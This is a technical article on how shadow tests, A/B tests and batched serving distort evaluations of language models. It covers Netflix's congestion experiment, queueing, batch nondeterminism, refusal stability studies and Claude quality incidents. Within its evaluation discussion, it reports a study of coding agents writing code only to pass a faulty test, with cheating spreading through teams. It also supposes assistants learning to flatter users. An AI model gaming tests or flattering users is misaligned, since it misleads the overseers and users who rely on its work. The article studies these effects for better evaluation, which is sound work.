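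With language models, the error can instead make the new model look slower than it would in normal use, because it can't use the old model's prefix cache. If the service copies a random tenth of individual requests, the new model will usually receive a follow-up question without having already processed the earlier part of the conversation. Copying every request from a tenth of conversations reduces this problem.

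Copying all traffic can double the computing needed at peak times. Pausing the copies or giving them lower priority than users' requests protects the service, but the data then misses the busiest hours and many of the performance faults that occur in them. A team that does this should at least record when the copying stopped.

### Only one turn of a conversation

In Toronto, the model's reading of one scan had no effect on the next scan, and the correct answer was eventually known from whether the child had surgery. *Validation is not enough* gives typical delays for such answers of one to three days for a model that predicts clinical deterioration, and three days to two weeks for one that predicts sepsis. Most chatbot replies never get such an answer, so a person or a grader has to judge them and will make some errors.

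Conversations are also hard to shadow-test because the user's next message responds to the old model. Suppose someone asks for help with a trip. The old model suggests three hotels, while the new one, unseen, asks about the budget. The user writes "the second one, please." If the service gives the new model the real conversation, the new model has to continue from the old model's reply. If the service inserts the new model's question instead, the user's message no longer makes sense. A shadow test is therefore faithful for only one turn. After that, it measures how the new model replies to a history it might never have produced. Replaying stored conversations has the same limit.

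This can bias a measurement of alignment in either direction. If the old model has flattered the user for ten turns, the new one may continue in the same tone and look more flattering than it is. The test can also miss a fault that the new model would have developed gradually, because the old model's careful replies keep it from starting.

For agents, shadow results can differ greatly from live results. Suppose a new agent has a 1% chance, at each of 20 steps, of making a mistake from which it does not recover. Running on its own, it will fail in about 18% of tasks (1 − 0.99²⁰). A shadow test that restarts it at every step from the old agent's position will measure the 1% rate. The team can calculate the 18% from that, but it will not learn what the new agent does after a mistake, which may be when the serious harm occurs.

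Filters have a similar problem. If a new filter had blocked a reply, the user might have rephrased the question, given up or complained, but the log contains only the conversation that followed the unblocked reply. To observe how users react to the block, the team has to let some of them use the new version, as Uber does once a model has passed its checks.

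## Netflix's experiment on a congested network: when both groups share the same capacity

Canaries and A/B tests assume that giving one user the new version does not affect anyone else. Statisticians call this the no-interference assumption. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) traces it to work by Cox in 1958 and gives farm trials as a case where it holds. If two plots are far enough apart, treating one does not affect the other. Users of an online service are seldom isolated in this way, because they share servers, networks and queues.

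Let T(p) be the average result for users of the new version when a share p of all users has it, and C(p) the average result for everyone else. An A/B test measures T(p) − C(p). The company wants to know T(1) − C(0), the average result if everyone had the new version minus the average result if nobody did. The two are equal if T and C stay the same at every value of p. If either changes with p, the two can differ, and a larger sample makes the estimate more precise without correcting that difference.

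In the spring of 2020, when lockdowns were straining the internet, Netflix capped the bitrate of its videos (the amount of data sent per second of viewing). The cap cut Netflix's traffic by 25% in many countries, and congestion fell at a number of internet providers. Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021), in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, then ran an A/B test on a very congested network to find out how the cap worked. Capped sessions had 5% lower throughput (the speed at which data arrived) and 5% more delay than uncapped ones, which suggested that the cap made congestion slightly worse, even though it was known to relieve it.

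### Two links as parallel worlds

To explain this, the researchers used two links between Netflix and one internet provider. Each could carry 100 gigabits per second, and both were congested at peak hours. During a baseline week with over five million viewing sessions, the links carried almost equal traffic and showed no significant difference in throughput or delay. Netflix has thousands of such links, but only these two suited the experiment.

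Over five days and about 14 million sessions, Netflix capped 95% of the sessions on link 1 and 5% of those on link 2. The researchers compared capped with uncapped sessions on each link, which gave them two ordinary A/B tests. To approximate the full effect, T(1) − C(0), they compared the capped majority on link 1 with the uncapped majority on link 2. They also compared the uncapped sessions on the two links to measure how the cap affected viewers who did not have it.

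| Measure | Ordinary A/B tests | Full effect | Effect on uncapped sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput | 5% lower in both | 12% higher | 16% higher |
| Shortest round trip of data | 5% and 12% longer | 24% shorter | 27% shorter |
| Delay before a video starts | No significant reduction | 10% shorter | 9% shorter |
| Video bitrate | Close to the full effect | 33% lower | Somewhat higher |

The ordinary A/B tests got the sign of the effect wrong for throughput and round-trip time. Capped sessions sent less data, so link 1 could carry more viewers before it filled up, and its congestion started later and ended earlier each day. The uncapped sessions on that link benefited too, so a comparison within the link missed most of the improvement. Capped sessions on link 1 were about 5% slower than the uncapped sessions beside them, which were 16% faster than the uncapped sessions on link 2. That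 implies a gain of about 11%, close to the 12% measured directly. The A/B tests estimated the effect on video bitrate fairly well because the cap acts on each session directly, whatever the other sessions do.

Two links are a small sample, and they were not identical: before the experiment, link 1 had 20% more sessions in which the video stopped to load. But no difference in throughput or delay during the baseline week could explain the reversals, and the analysis of the full effect used the cautious assumption that all sessions in the same hour were perfectly correlated. The evidence that the ordinary test was wrong on these links is therefore strong, although the size of the error would be different elsewhere.

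Interference can also make a useless change look good. In the laboratory, Spang and colleagues had ten applications share one link, each using one or two connections. Whatever the mix, applications with two connections got twice the throughput of those with one. When all ten used two, none was faster than when all ten used one, and the share of data that had to be resent tripled. A coding agent that sends its requests to a model in parallel could look faster in an A/B test in the same way, by taking server time from the control group.

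An A/B test generally underestimates the benefit of a version that relieves shared capacity and overestimates the benefit of one that uses more of it. AI companies should worry more about overestimates, since a new model that reasons for longer before answering needs more computing for each request.

### A queue for an AI service

Suppose that one server answers requests one at a time, in order of arrival. Requests arrive at random, 8 a second on average. Each takes 0.1 seconds on average, and the times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are much longer. The mean wait before the server starts on a request is

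W = λE[S²] / (2(1 − ρ))

where λ is the number of arrivals per second, S is the time a request takes, E[S²] is the average of its square, and ρ is the share of the time that the server is busy. Here ρ is 0.8. For exponential times, E[S²] is twice the square of the mean, or 0.02, so W = 8 × 0.02 / (2 × 0.2) = 0.40 seconds.

The team now sends 10% of requests to a new model that takes 0.2 seconds on average. The server is busy 88% of the time, E[S²] rises to 0.026, and the mean wait rises to 0.87 seconds for everyone, because both groups share the same queue. Including the time to answer, a request takes 0.97 seconds with the old model and 1.07 with the new one. The A/B test compares only these two times, so it shows that the new model is 0.1 seconds slower but misses the increase from 0.50 to 0.97 seconds for users of the old model.

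| Share of requests sent to the new model | Server busy | Mean wait | Total time, old model | Total time, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 0.40 s | 0.50 s | – |
| 5% | 84% | 0.58 s | 0.68 s | 0.78 s |
| 10% | 88% | 0.87 s | 0.97 s | 1.07 s |
| 20% | 96% | 3.20 s | 3.30 s | 3.40 s |
| 25% or more | 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

The difference between the groups stays at 0.1 seconds until the service fails. At full rollout, 8 requests arrive each second, but the server can complete only 5. After ten minutes, 1,800 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait six minutes.

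A team can predict this failure from a small canary if it measures the computing time that each request uses. If a server is already 80% busy, doubling the time per request would require 160% of its capacity. The team can also see the problem in the control group, whose response time nearly doubles when the canary starts. Spang and colleagues recommend checking for this during a gradual rollout by comparing the control group's results at each stage with those from before the rollout. Because the results come from different times, a busy weekend can distort the comparison. A change like the bitrate cap might also never reach the later stages, because it looks bad in the early ones.

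AI servers process requests in batches, so those behind a long request don't simply wait for it to finish. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) measured how load affects a small language model, Qwen3-8B, running on one graphics chip, by sending it bursts of simultaneous requests. When a burst grew from 8 to 56 requests, the chip's total output tripled, but it produced each long, reasoned answer at about half the speed. The share of these answers that arrived within 45 seconds fell from 79.2% to 1.4%.

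In a separate, more reassuring test, Barazandeh and colleagues kept the burst at 56 requests but switched 42 of them from short answers to long, reasoned ones. Six other short requests slowed down by only 0.15 seconds on average. But a burst of fixed size leaves out an effect that occurs in a live service, where the number of requests in progress is the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one takes. A model that takes twice as long per answer therefore doubles the number in progress, so the jump from 8 requests to 56 is probably the better guide to a full rollout. Because the size of a batch can also slightly change the answers, this interference may affect measures of behaviour as well as speed.

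Limited staff capacity can cause a similar problem. *Operational Dosage* (2024), which grew out of trials in digital health, studies services with a fixed capacity and finds that enrolling more people in a trial does not necessarily make an effect easier to detect. If a new chatbot passed difficult conversations to a fixed number of staff, each user would get less help from them as the test group grew.

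### Separating the groups, and what it costs

The most direct fix is to give each version its own servers, in proportion to its traffic. If the new model in the example had a tenth of the traffic and a tenth of the capacity, its servers would be overloaded immediately. The test would then show what a full rollout would do, but a tenth of the users would experience the overload.

Small pools are less efficient than large ones. If ten servers like the one in the example together receive 80 requests a second, the mean wait is about 0.02 seconds when they share one queue and 0.40 seconds when each has its own. A canary alone on one server would therefore look slower than the other nine sharing a queue, even if it ran the same version, so the control group needs a separate pool of the same size. Separate pools also cannot use each other's spare capacity. *Prism* (2025) tested a fixed division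 of a chip's memory between two models. When one model fell idle, its weights still filled its share of the memory, so the other model could not use that space when its demand surged.

The separation may also be incomplete. *Predictable LLM Serving on GPU Clusters* (Darzi, Bharadwaj and Balija, 2025) reports that neighbouring jobs on shared machines often slow a language model down by competing for the internal connections that carry data to the chips. Two pools may also depend on the same database, the problem Google describes for canaries.

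Another remedy is a switchback experiment, in which the whole service runs one version at a time, chosen at random for each period. Users then compete for capacity only with others on the same version. Spang and colleagues recommend running one on a small, self-contained part of a network, with periods of about a day. They simulated a switchback with their own data by taking capped days from link 1 and uncapped days from link 2, as if there were only one link. For every measure, its confidence interval included the estimate from the paired links. A single switch from uncapped to capped between Thursday and Friday gave a biased estimate of throughput because the uncapped days were weekdays and the capped days were mostly a weekend.

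Switchbacks yield little data for the traffic they use. A cautious analysis treats each period as one observation, even if it contains millions of replies. If the new version runs on three days out of five, there are only ten ways to choose the days. A test that relies only on the random choice of days then cannot give a p-value below 0.1, so it can never meet the usual 5% standard. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) makes the general point that the number of observations alone does not determine how well such an experiment can detect an effect.

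Shorter periods give more observations but increase carryover, the effect of one period on the next. In the queue example, an hour of the new model would leave 10,800 requests waiting. The old model can complete 10 requests a second while 8 more arrive, so it would need 90 minutes to clear the backlog. With one-hour periods, the old model's turn would end before it had cleared the backlog, and it would seem much slower than it is. In a chat service, the old model would also have to continue conversations that the new one had begun.

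The usual way to deal with carryover is to discard the data from the start of each period. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, calculated how much this helps in systems where carryover fades quickly. In a standard switchback, the error shrinks with the cube root of the experiment's length, so halving the error requires running the experiment eight times as long. Discarding a suitable part of each period reduces this to a little more than four times as long. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) describes a way to estimate from the data how long carryover lasts.

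A model of the queue can reduce the amount of data needed. Li, Johari and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting Under Stochastic Congestion*, studied small price changes in a service with one server, where customers may leave if the queue is too long. A server that works whenever anyone is waiting serves customers in proportion to the time it is busy, so recording how long it is idle can give a more accurate estimate than counting customers. Their method also works when each customer gets a random price, without switching the whole service between prices. It depends on the queue behaving as the model assumes, which an operator of thousands of chips would have to check.

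A third approach is to assign whole clusters, such as regions or client companies, to one version. This works if users compete mainly with others in their own cluster. It makes estimates much less precise, because users in the same cluster resemble one another, so measuring rare misbehaviour requires many small clusters. Suppose that each region supplies 100,000 replies and the correlation between any two replies from the same region is only 0.001. Each region then provides about as much information as 990 independent replies. If a team needs 235,000 independent replies per group to detect a rare failure doubling from 10 to 20 per 100,000, it would need over 230 regions in each group.

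### When both versions learn from the same data

Groups with separate servers can still affect each other if both versions train on the same data. This often happens with recommender systems, which choose videos or products for users and learn from their clicks. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) examined a test in which a large platform promoted recently published content in some countries and not in others. People in the control countries also watched more recent content, especially where their tastes overlapped with those of the treated countries, probably because treated users' clicks taught the shared system which new items were good. The evidence is a correlation across countries, which the researchers acknowledge is not fully rigorous.

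*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), which reports a field experiment on a video platform, argues that such sharing makes the measured effect too small, but that the problem is limited because only 10% of users had the new version. A small test group protects the control group, but the new version then learns mostly from the old version's users, so its results may be weak evidence of how it would perform alone.

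Sharing data can even reverse the ranking of two algorithms. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove this for a simple kind of recommender. A "greedy" algorithm always recommends the item that has done best so far. On its own, it may settle on a mediocre item and never discover a better one, so its losses keep growing in proportion to time. In a shared test, the other algorithm tries unfamiliar items and takes the losses from the bad ones, while the greedy algorithm uses the results without those losses and scores better. If the worse algorithm's fault is that it experiments too much, the test still ranks the two correctly. The paper proposes monitoring the whole service during a gradual rollout. If the service gets worse as the apparent winner receives more traffic, the test has probably picked the wrong one.

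Training each version only on its own group's data removes the sharing but leaves each version with less data to learn from, especially the one with the smaller group. As a partial remedy, Brennan and colleagues describe comparing two groups of equal size and leaving all other users out of the analysis. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) keeps the shared data but weights each example by how likely it was to come from one version or the other, a probability that can be hard to estimate. Measuring the bias directly takes substantial resources. To obtain an uncontaminated model for automated ad bidding, *BAFF* (2026) ran one model on all traffic for two days, until no other model's records remained in its training data.

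The same problem arises when language models learn from live users, as Cursor's Composer does. Suppose a test compares two versions of an assistant, and one gets better ratings because it flatters users. If both versions train on the pooled ratings, the control version will learn to flatter too. The measured difference in flattery will shrink while both versions get worse. Adding a frozen copy of the old version as a second control would reveal the change.

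### Users and agents that respond to what they see

Even with separate servers and data, a model's replies affect what the user asks next. *When Both Sides Adapt* gives an invented example in which two models draft emails and a draft succeeds if the user copies it. Both models succeed on 90% of routine emails. On difficult ones, the new model succeeds 70% of the time and the old one 30%. The new model's routine drafts are also more often excellent, so more of its users go on to ask for something difficult. In the second round, the new model succeeds 72% of the time and the old one 83%, so the old model scores higher in the A/B test although the new one is at least as good at both tasks. Reporting results separately for each kind of task would correct the error. Misbehaviour rates also need to be reported by task, because users may trust a better model with riskier work.

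AI agents that work together can influence one another more directly. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and forbade them to write code just to pass it. Among agents working alone, 7% did so anyway. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The study traced the increase to a sentence in the team's instructions that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents given the same sentence and an empty record cheated in 30 of 68 cases. In later rounds, the record listed the code each teammate had submitted and marked whatever passed the tests as accepted, so agents could copy a successful cheat.

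If a company replaced a few agents in each team with a new version that cheats, the old agents might copy the cheats they saw accepted. The comparison would then show little difference between the versions. Assigning whole teams to one version avoids this if the teams cannot see one another's work. A trial with 20 teams of 16 agents then has 20 independent units instead of 320.

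## How server load changes a model's answers, including its refusals

Heavy load can change a model's answers as well as delay them. The effect is easiest to see at temperature zero. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always get the same reply. In practice, the replies often differ, even when nobody has changed the model.

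*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains how server load can change a model's answers. Load affects the batch size, which affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and that order can change the sum.

### From rounding to a different reply

Chips store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so they round results, and the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps three digits. If it adds 4 to 1230, it gets 1234, which it rounds to 1230, and adding a second 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which it rounds to 1240. Real chips keep more digits but have the same problem. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

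A language model computes vast numbers of sums for every token, and the software divides them among the chip's cores. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding a, b, c and d on a chip with two cores. If the batch holds one request, one core adds a + b, the other adds c + d, and the chip combines the two results. If the batch holds four requests, there is enough work for each core to handle whole requests, so a single core computes ((a + b) + c) + d. Each method suits its batch size, but the two results can differ in their last digits.

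Thinking Machines Lab found that little of the variation comes from cores finishing in an unpredictable order, which engineers often blamed. A chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets exactly the same result every time. A whole pass through a model is repeatable too, if the batch contains the same requests. But each user controls only one request in the batch. The others can also affect the result, and they change from minute to minute without the user seeing them.

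Batch sizes also follow the daily cycle of traffic. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that hosted models receive the fewest requests between 6 and 8 in the morning. Tests run during those hours will therefore tend to share smaller batches than tests run in the afternoon, unless the operator switches off servers overnight.

A difference in the last digit usually has no visible effect, because one token is far more probable than the rest. When two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one the model picks. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities for a prompt batched with different questions. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, and the replies diverge.

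Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to a large open model from Alibaba. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

### How much load changes

Load changes the wording of answers far more than their accuracy. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave two open models 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature zero, first 8 at a time, then 64 at a time, then all at once. The text changed on 790 problems for one model and 484 for the other, but the final answer changed on only 33 and 16. The share of correct answers varied by no more than 0.3 percentage points, because new mistakes and new successes largely cancelled out. Teams can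 mostly ignore these changes when they report average accuracy, but not when they use answers to particular prompts to decide whether a model is safe.

When a model acts as an agent, a change in its answer can change what it does. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2 of 188 tests, a model called a software tool differently when only the other requests in the batch had changed.

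Some users also suspect that chatbots become less capable at busy hours, which would be a different and larger effect. For *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the same physics question ten times every three hours for about three months, at temperature 1. They averaged the scores in each set of ten and attributed 20% of the variance in those averages to daily and weekly rhythms. They suggest that operators may save computing at busy times in ways that lower quality, but did not establish a cause.

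The evidence for any rhythm is weak. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so by chance alone, averages of ten scores should have a standard deviation of 0.26/√10 = 0.082. The study's figures imply 0.083, so chance can account for almost all the variation between averages. The statistical test also had a 5% chance of showing a false peak at each of nearly 90 frequencies. Noise alone would produce about four peaks, and Tschisgale and Wulff found six.

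### What it costs to remove the effect

Thinking Machines Lab addressed this by writing batch-invariant operations, which add the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size. The hardest part was attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. To keep idle cores busy, standard software may split a text of 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250, with the number of pieces depending on the batch. The new version fixes the piece length instead, giving three pieces of 256 tokens and one of 232. With these operations, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

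The remedy slows the model down because the software can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 short answers with a smaller model in 26 seconds using standard software. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42.

Developers adopted the operations quickly. Within two weeks, the team behind SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, announced a version in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). But later measurements showed larger slowdowns. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 11 requests together and got 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 needed repeatable output, the software moved the whole batch to the slower operations, and the rate fell to 415. Zhao and colleagues found an even larger slowdown with a batch of 32 requests,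 where the time for each new token rose from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds.

Methods with less overhead appeared during 2026. Zhao and colleagues kept the standard operations but made every batch look the same size to the chip. Their software reads each prompt alone, then fills any empty places in the batch with dummy entries while the model writes. This suits a busy server, but it wastes most of the chip's work when only one user is active. Gond and colleagues' software lets the model write at normal speed, then rechecks the tokens in fixed-size blocks and rewrites from the first mismatch. It does this extra work only for requests that need repeatable output. Xin and colleagues found that many fast operations already give the same result in any batch, so they held only the software's choice between operations constant.

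| Test | Standard software | Batch-invariant mode | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab: 1,000 short answers | 26 s | 42 s | – |
| Zhao and colleagues: one new token for each of 32 requests | 19.4 ms | 88.4 ms | 32.6 ms |
| Xin and colleagues: time per token, relative to standard | 1 | 1.67 to 10.3 | 1.04 to 1.17 |

The Chinese company DeepSeek built batch-invariant operations into both its training and its serving software, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead as minimal. vLLM, a widely used serving program, still offers them only as an option. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* labels the feature as beta and warns that it may reduce performance.

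Batch invariance also leaves other causes of variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that answers can change with the number and version of the chips, especially in models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic, for example, serves its models on chips from three makers, so batch invariance alone would not make all its servers give the same answers.

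Repeatable answers can also mislead an evaluator. If a prompt is close to the line between refusal and compliance, batch-invariant software will give the same result every time, while users on standard software may sometimes get a refusal and sometimes an answer. Batch-invariant mode can show whether batching caused a difference, but to estimate what users experience, evaluators have to test the mode that serves them.

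### Whether batching moves refusals

When two tokens are nearly tied at the start of a reply, a rounding difference could decide whether a model refuses a dangerous request. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) notes that the first few tokens usually show whether a model is refusing. Gond and colleagues found that replies written under changing load typically matched a reference copy for hundreds of tokens before diverging. Most rounding differences therefore take effect too late to turn a refusal into an answer.

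*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports four studies that tested refusals directly, all at temperature zero. The first used three small open models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and batches of 1 to 32 requests. It combined safety prompts, such as harmful requests and attempts to talk a model out of refusing, with ordinary questions on knowledge and reasoning. Across 31,410 scored results, changing the batch conditions changed the automatic scorer's label on 0.51% of safety results and 0.14% of ordinary ones.

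A reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes in safety behaviour and found that only 17 were genuine. In the rest, the scorer had made mistakes, such as treating a reworded refusal as a different decision. Correcting for these mistakes lowers the overall rate to about 0.16%, which is close to the uncorrected figure for ordinary questions. The first study therefore gives little reason to think that batching affects safety behaviour more than other behaviour.

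The second study covered 15 models and 127,224 records, and it found no general bias against safety. Labels on safety prompts changed 0.94 times as often as labels on ordinary ones. The rate for safety prompts ranged from zero in some models to 2.39% in the most fragile. The share of replies whose text changed predicted which models were fragile, with a correlation of 0.91, but the type of alignment training did not. A team could measure text changes as a first check, since comparing two texts needs no grader. Where refusals changed, 159 cases went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way.

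Next, Kadadekar tested whether the content of the other requests in a batch matters. The study compared five mixtures of requests in batches of eight, with 14,250 records, and found no overall effect. However, it could only detect differences of 4.7 percentage points or more, about thirty times the corrected rate from the first study, and the server's records confirmed a shared batch in only 22.1% of cases. Of the 31 changes with a clear direction, 28 were towards unsafe answers. This split is unlikely to be chance, but the 15-model study found the opposite tendency, and 31 cases are too few to justify separating users' requests by content.

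In the last study, Kadadekar tested the cause by running 55 cases flagged in the first study twice each on the same type of chip. 22 of the labels changed with standard vLLM, but no labels or text changed with the batch-invariant setting. This is strong evidence that the order of arithmetic caused the changes, because the prompts, models and chips stayed the same. The result doesn't show how common such changes are, because Kadadekar chose cases whose labels had changed before.

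The evidence has other limits. Most of the models were small, and only one person reviewed the 63 cases. The 15-model study used the same kind of automatic scoring that was wrong in nearly three quarters of the cases reviewed, so its rates may be too high. Kadadekar makes no claim about very large models or about temperatures above zero. The evidence suggests that batching can change a refusal, but rarely, and mostly on prompts where the model was already close to switching between refusing and answering.

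### Random sampling changes more refusals

Most chat services use a temperature above zero, so chance affects the choice of every token. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often this changes whether a model refuses. Four open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, answered 876 harmful prompts five times at each of four temperatures. Each run used a different random seed, the number that starts the software's sequence of random choices. A Claude model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. The table shows the share of prompts whose five replies did not all get the same label.

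| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Average | 7.8% | 19.4% |

The seed has no effect at temperature zero, so the first column reflects other causes. Batch arithmetic is probably one, since Larsen used standard vLLM, and the grader is another. Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same reply all five times on 154 prompts, yet the grader labeled those identical replies inconsistently on 9 of the prompts. If it was as inconsistent on the other prompts, it would account for about 50 of that model's 81 label changes at temperature zero. For Llama, the same check found inconsistent labels on only one of 643 prompts.

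Larsen's 7.8% is not directly comparable to Kadadekar's 0.16%, because Larsen counts a prompt if any of five replies gets a different label, allows three labels instead of two, and uses only harmful prompts. A comparison within Larsen's own data is fairer. Raising the temperature to 1 more than doubled the share of prompts with inconsistent labels, and the starting figure already included both batching effects and grader errors. Random sampling is therefore a larger source of noise in these models than those two combined.

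The percentages make many of the inconsistencies look more alarming than they are. In a closer analysis of Llama, 89% of copyright requests were unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm requests were. Partial answers also inflate the count. Across all temperatures and models, 24.9% of prompts had at least one change of label, but only 11.4% did when partial answers were treated as refusals.

### Testing refusals under realistic conditions

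An evaluation of refusals should run on the same software, chips, batch settings and temperature that users get. Batch settings matter even more when the serving software is faulty. Anthropic, for example, had a fault that appeared only at certain batch sizes. If the service is busiest in the afternoon, the team should run part of the test then, or imitate the afternoon's load on separate servers.

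Each important prompt also needs several runs. For Llama, Larsen found that a single run agreed with the majority of five in 98.7% of cases at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. But the majority is a poor measure for dangerous requests, because a user who gets a refusal can ask again. If a model complies with a request one time in ten, the majority of five runs will almost always be a refusal, yet a user who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A tester would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. The share of runs in which the model complied is therefore a more useful measure than the majority.

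Repeats are less useful for estimating an average refusal rate. With m prompts and k runs of each, the variance of the estimate is

B/m + W/(mk)

where B is the variance in compliance rates between prompts and W is the average variance between runs of the same prompt. If the team can afford N runs in total, then m = N/k and the variance becomes (kB + W)/N, which is smallest when k = 1. A team with plenty of suitable prompts should therefore use new ones to estimate the average, and keep the repeats for prompts where a single harmful answer would matter.

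Kadadekar also recommends pairing safety prompts with ordinary ones. If a new serving setting changes 2% of refusals and 2% of answers to history questions, it has affected the model's answers in general. If it changes 2% of refusals but hardly any history answers, the team has a safety problem to investigate, though someone should first read a sample of the changed replies to rule out grader errors.

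Because sampling is random, an A-A test, which compares the old model with itself, is also worth running before any comparison between models. In Larsen's test at temperature 1, two sets of five Llama runs could show many differences even with no change to the model.

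## Two periods of degraded Claude quality, in 2025 and 2026, that evaluations missed

In August 2025 and again in March 2026, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's evaluations did not show the problem at first, but both times its engineers eventually traced the complaints to real causes. Anthropic's September 2025 report describes three faults in the software that runs its models, and its April 2026 report describes three changes to its coding assistant, Claude Code. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are the small, medium and large Claude models.

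| Cause | In service | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests sent to long-context servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted tokens | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Some replies from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler fault | Late August to 12 September 2025 | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Claude Code users who kept the default |
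| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Claude Code sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Claude Code with three of the models |

### Three faults in the serving software

In August 2025, Anthropic was preparing servers for prompts of up to a million tokens when its routing software mistakenly began sending them 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, which had short prompts. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change unintentionally sent many more short prompts there. Two days later, the share reached 16% for an hour. Anthropic does not say why the long-context servers gave worse answers to short prompts, or how much worse.

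Sticky routing, which tends to keep a user on the same server, concentrated the harm on fewer users. Suppose 1,000 users send 20 messages each and 0.8% of messages go to the wrong servers. If the router picks a server afresh for every message, about 148 users get at least one bad reply, and hardly anyone gets more than two. If it always keeps each user on the same server, only 8 users get bad replies, but they get 20 each. Anthropic's routing was somewhere in between, and about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% for customers using Claude through Amazon's cloud and was almost zero for those on Google's. People could therefore honestly report very different experiences of the same model online.

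The corrupted tokens came from a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the reply, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its release process.

The compiler fault was the hardest to find. Claude is too large for one chip, so several chips compare their results to find the most probable candidates for each token. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates software into chip instructions, converted some steps to 32-bit to save time. Different steps could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the best token sometimes dropped out of the list of candidates.

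Engineers had noticed the missing token in December 2024, in tests at temperature zero, and had added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, thinking they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding a second fault, in a fast, approximate method of finding the top candidates. At certain batch sizes and in certain model configurations, this method returned completely wrong results. It could discard the most probable token, whereas ordinary batching effects change only the last digits of a probability.

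Whether the fault appeared also depended on which operations ran just before or after it, and on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same prompt could fail on one request and work on the next. Anthropic eventually replaced the approximate method with an exact one that was slightly less efficient. Its engineers could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there too.

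InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of software at a time. The criticism is fair for this fault, because a unit test could have compared the approximate method with the exact one at many batch sizes, with no grader and no sampling noise. It might still have missed a fault that depended on neighbouring operations, and it would not have caught the routing fault.

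### How an average hides a local fault

Before a full release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements on a change, has engineers try it out, and deploys it to a small canary group. The company says these checks missed the degradation because the evaluations were noisy and because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding agent that writes a syntax error may read the error message and correct it. A benchmark then records a success, although a user would have waited longer.

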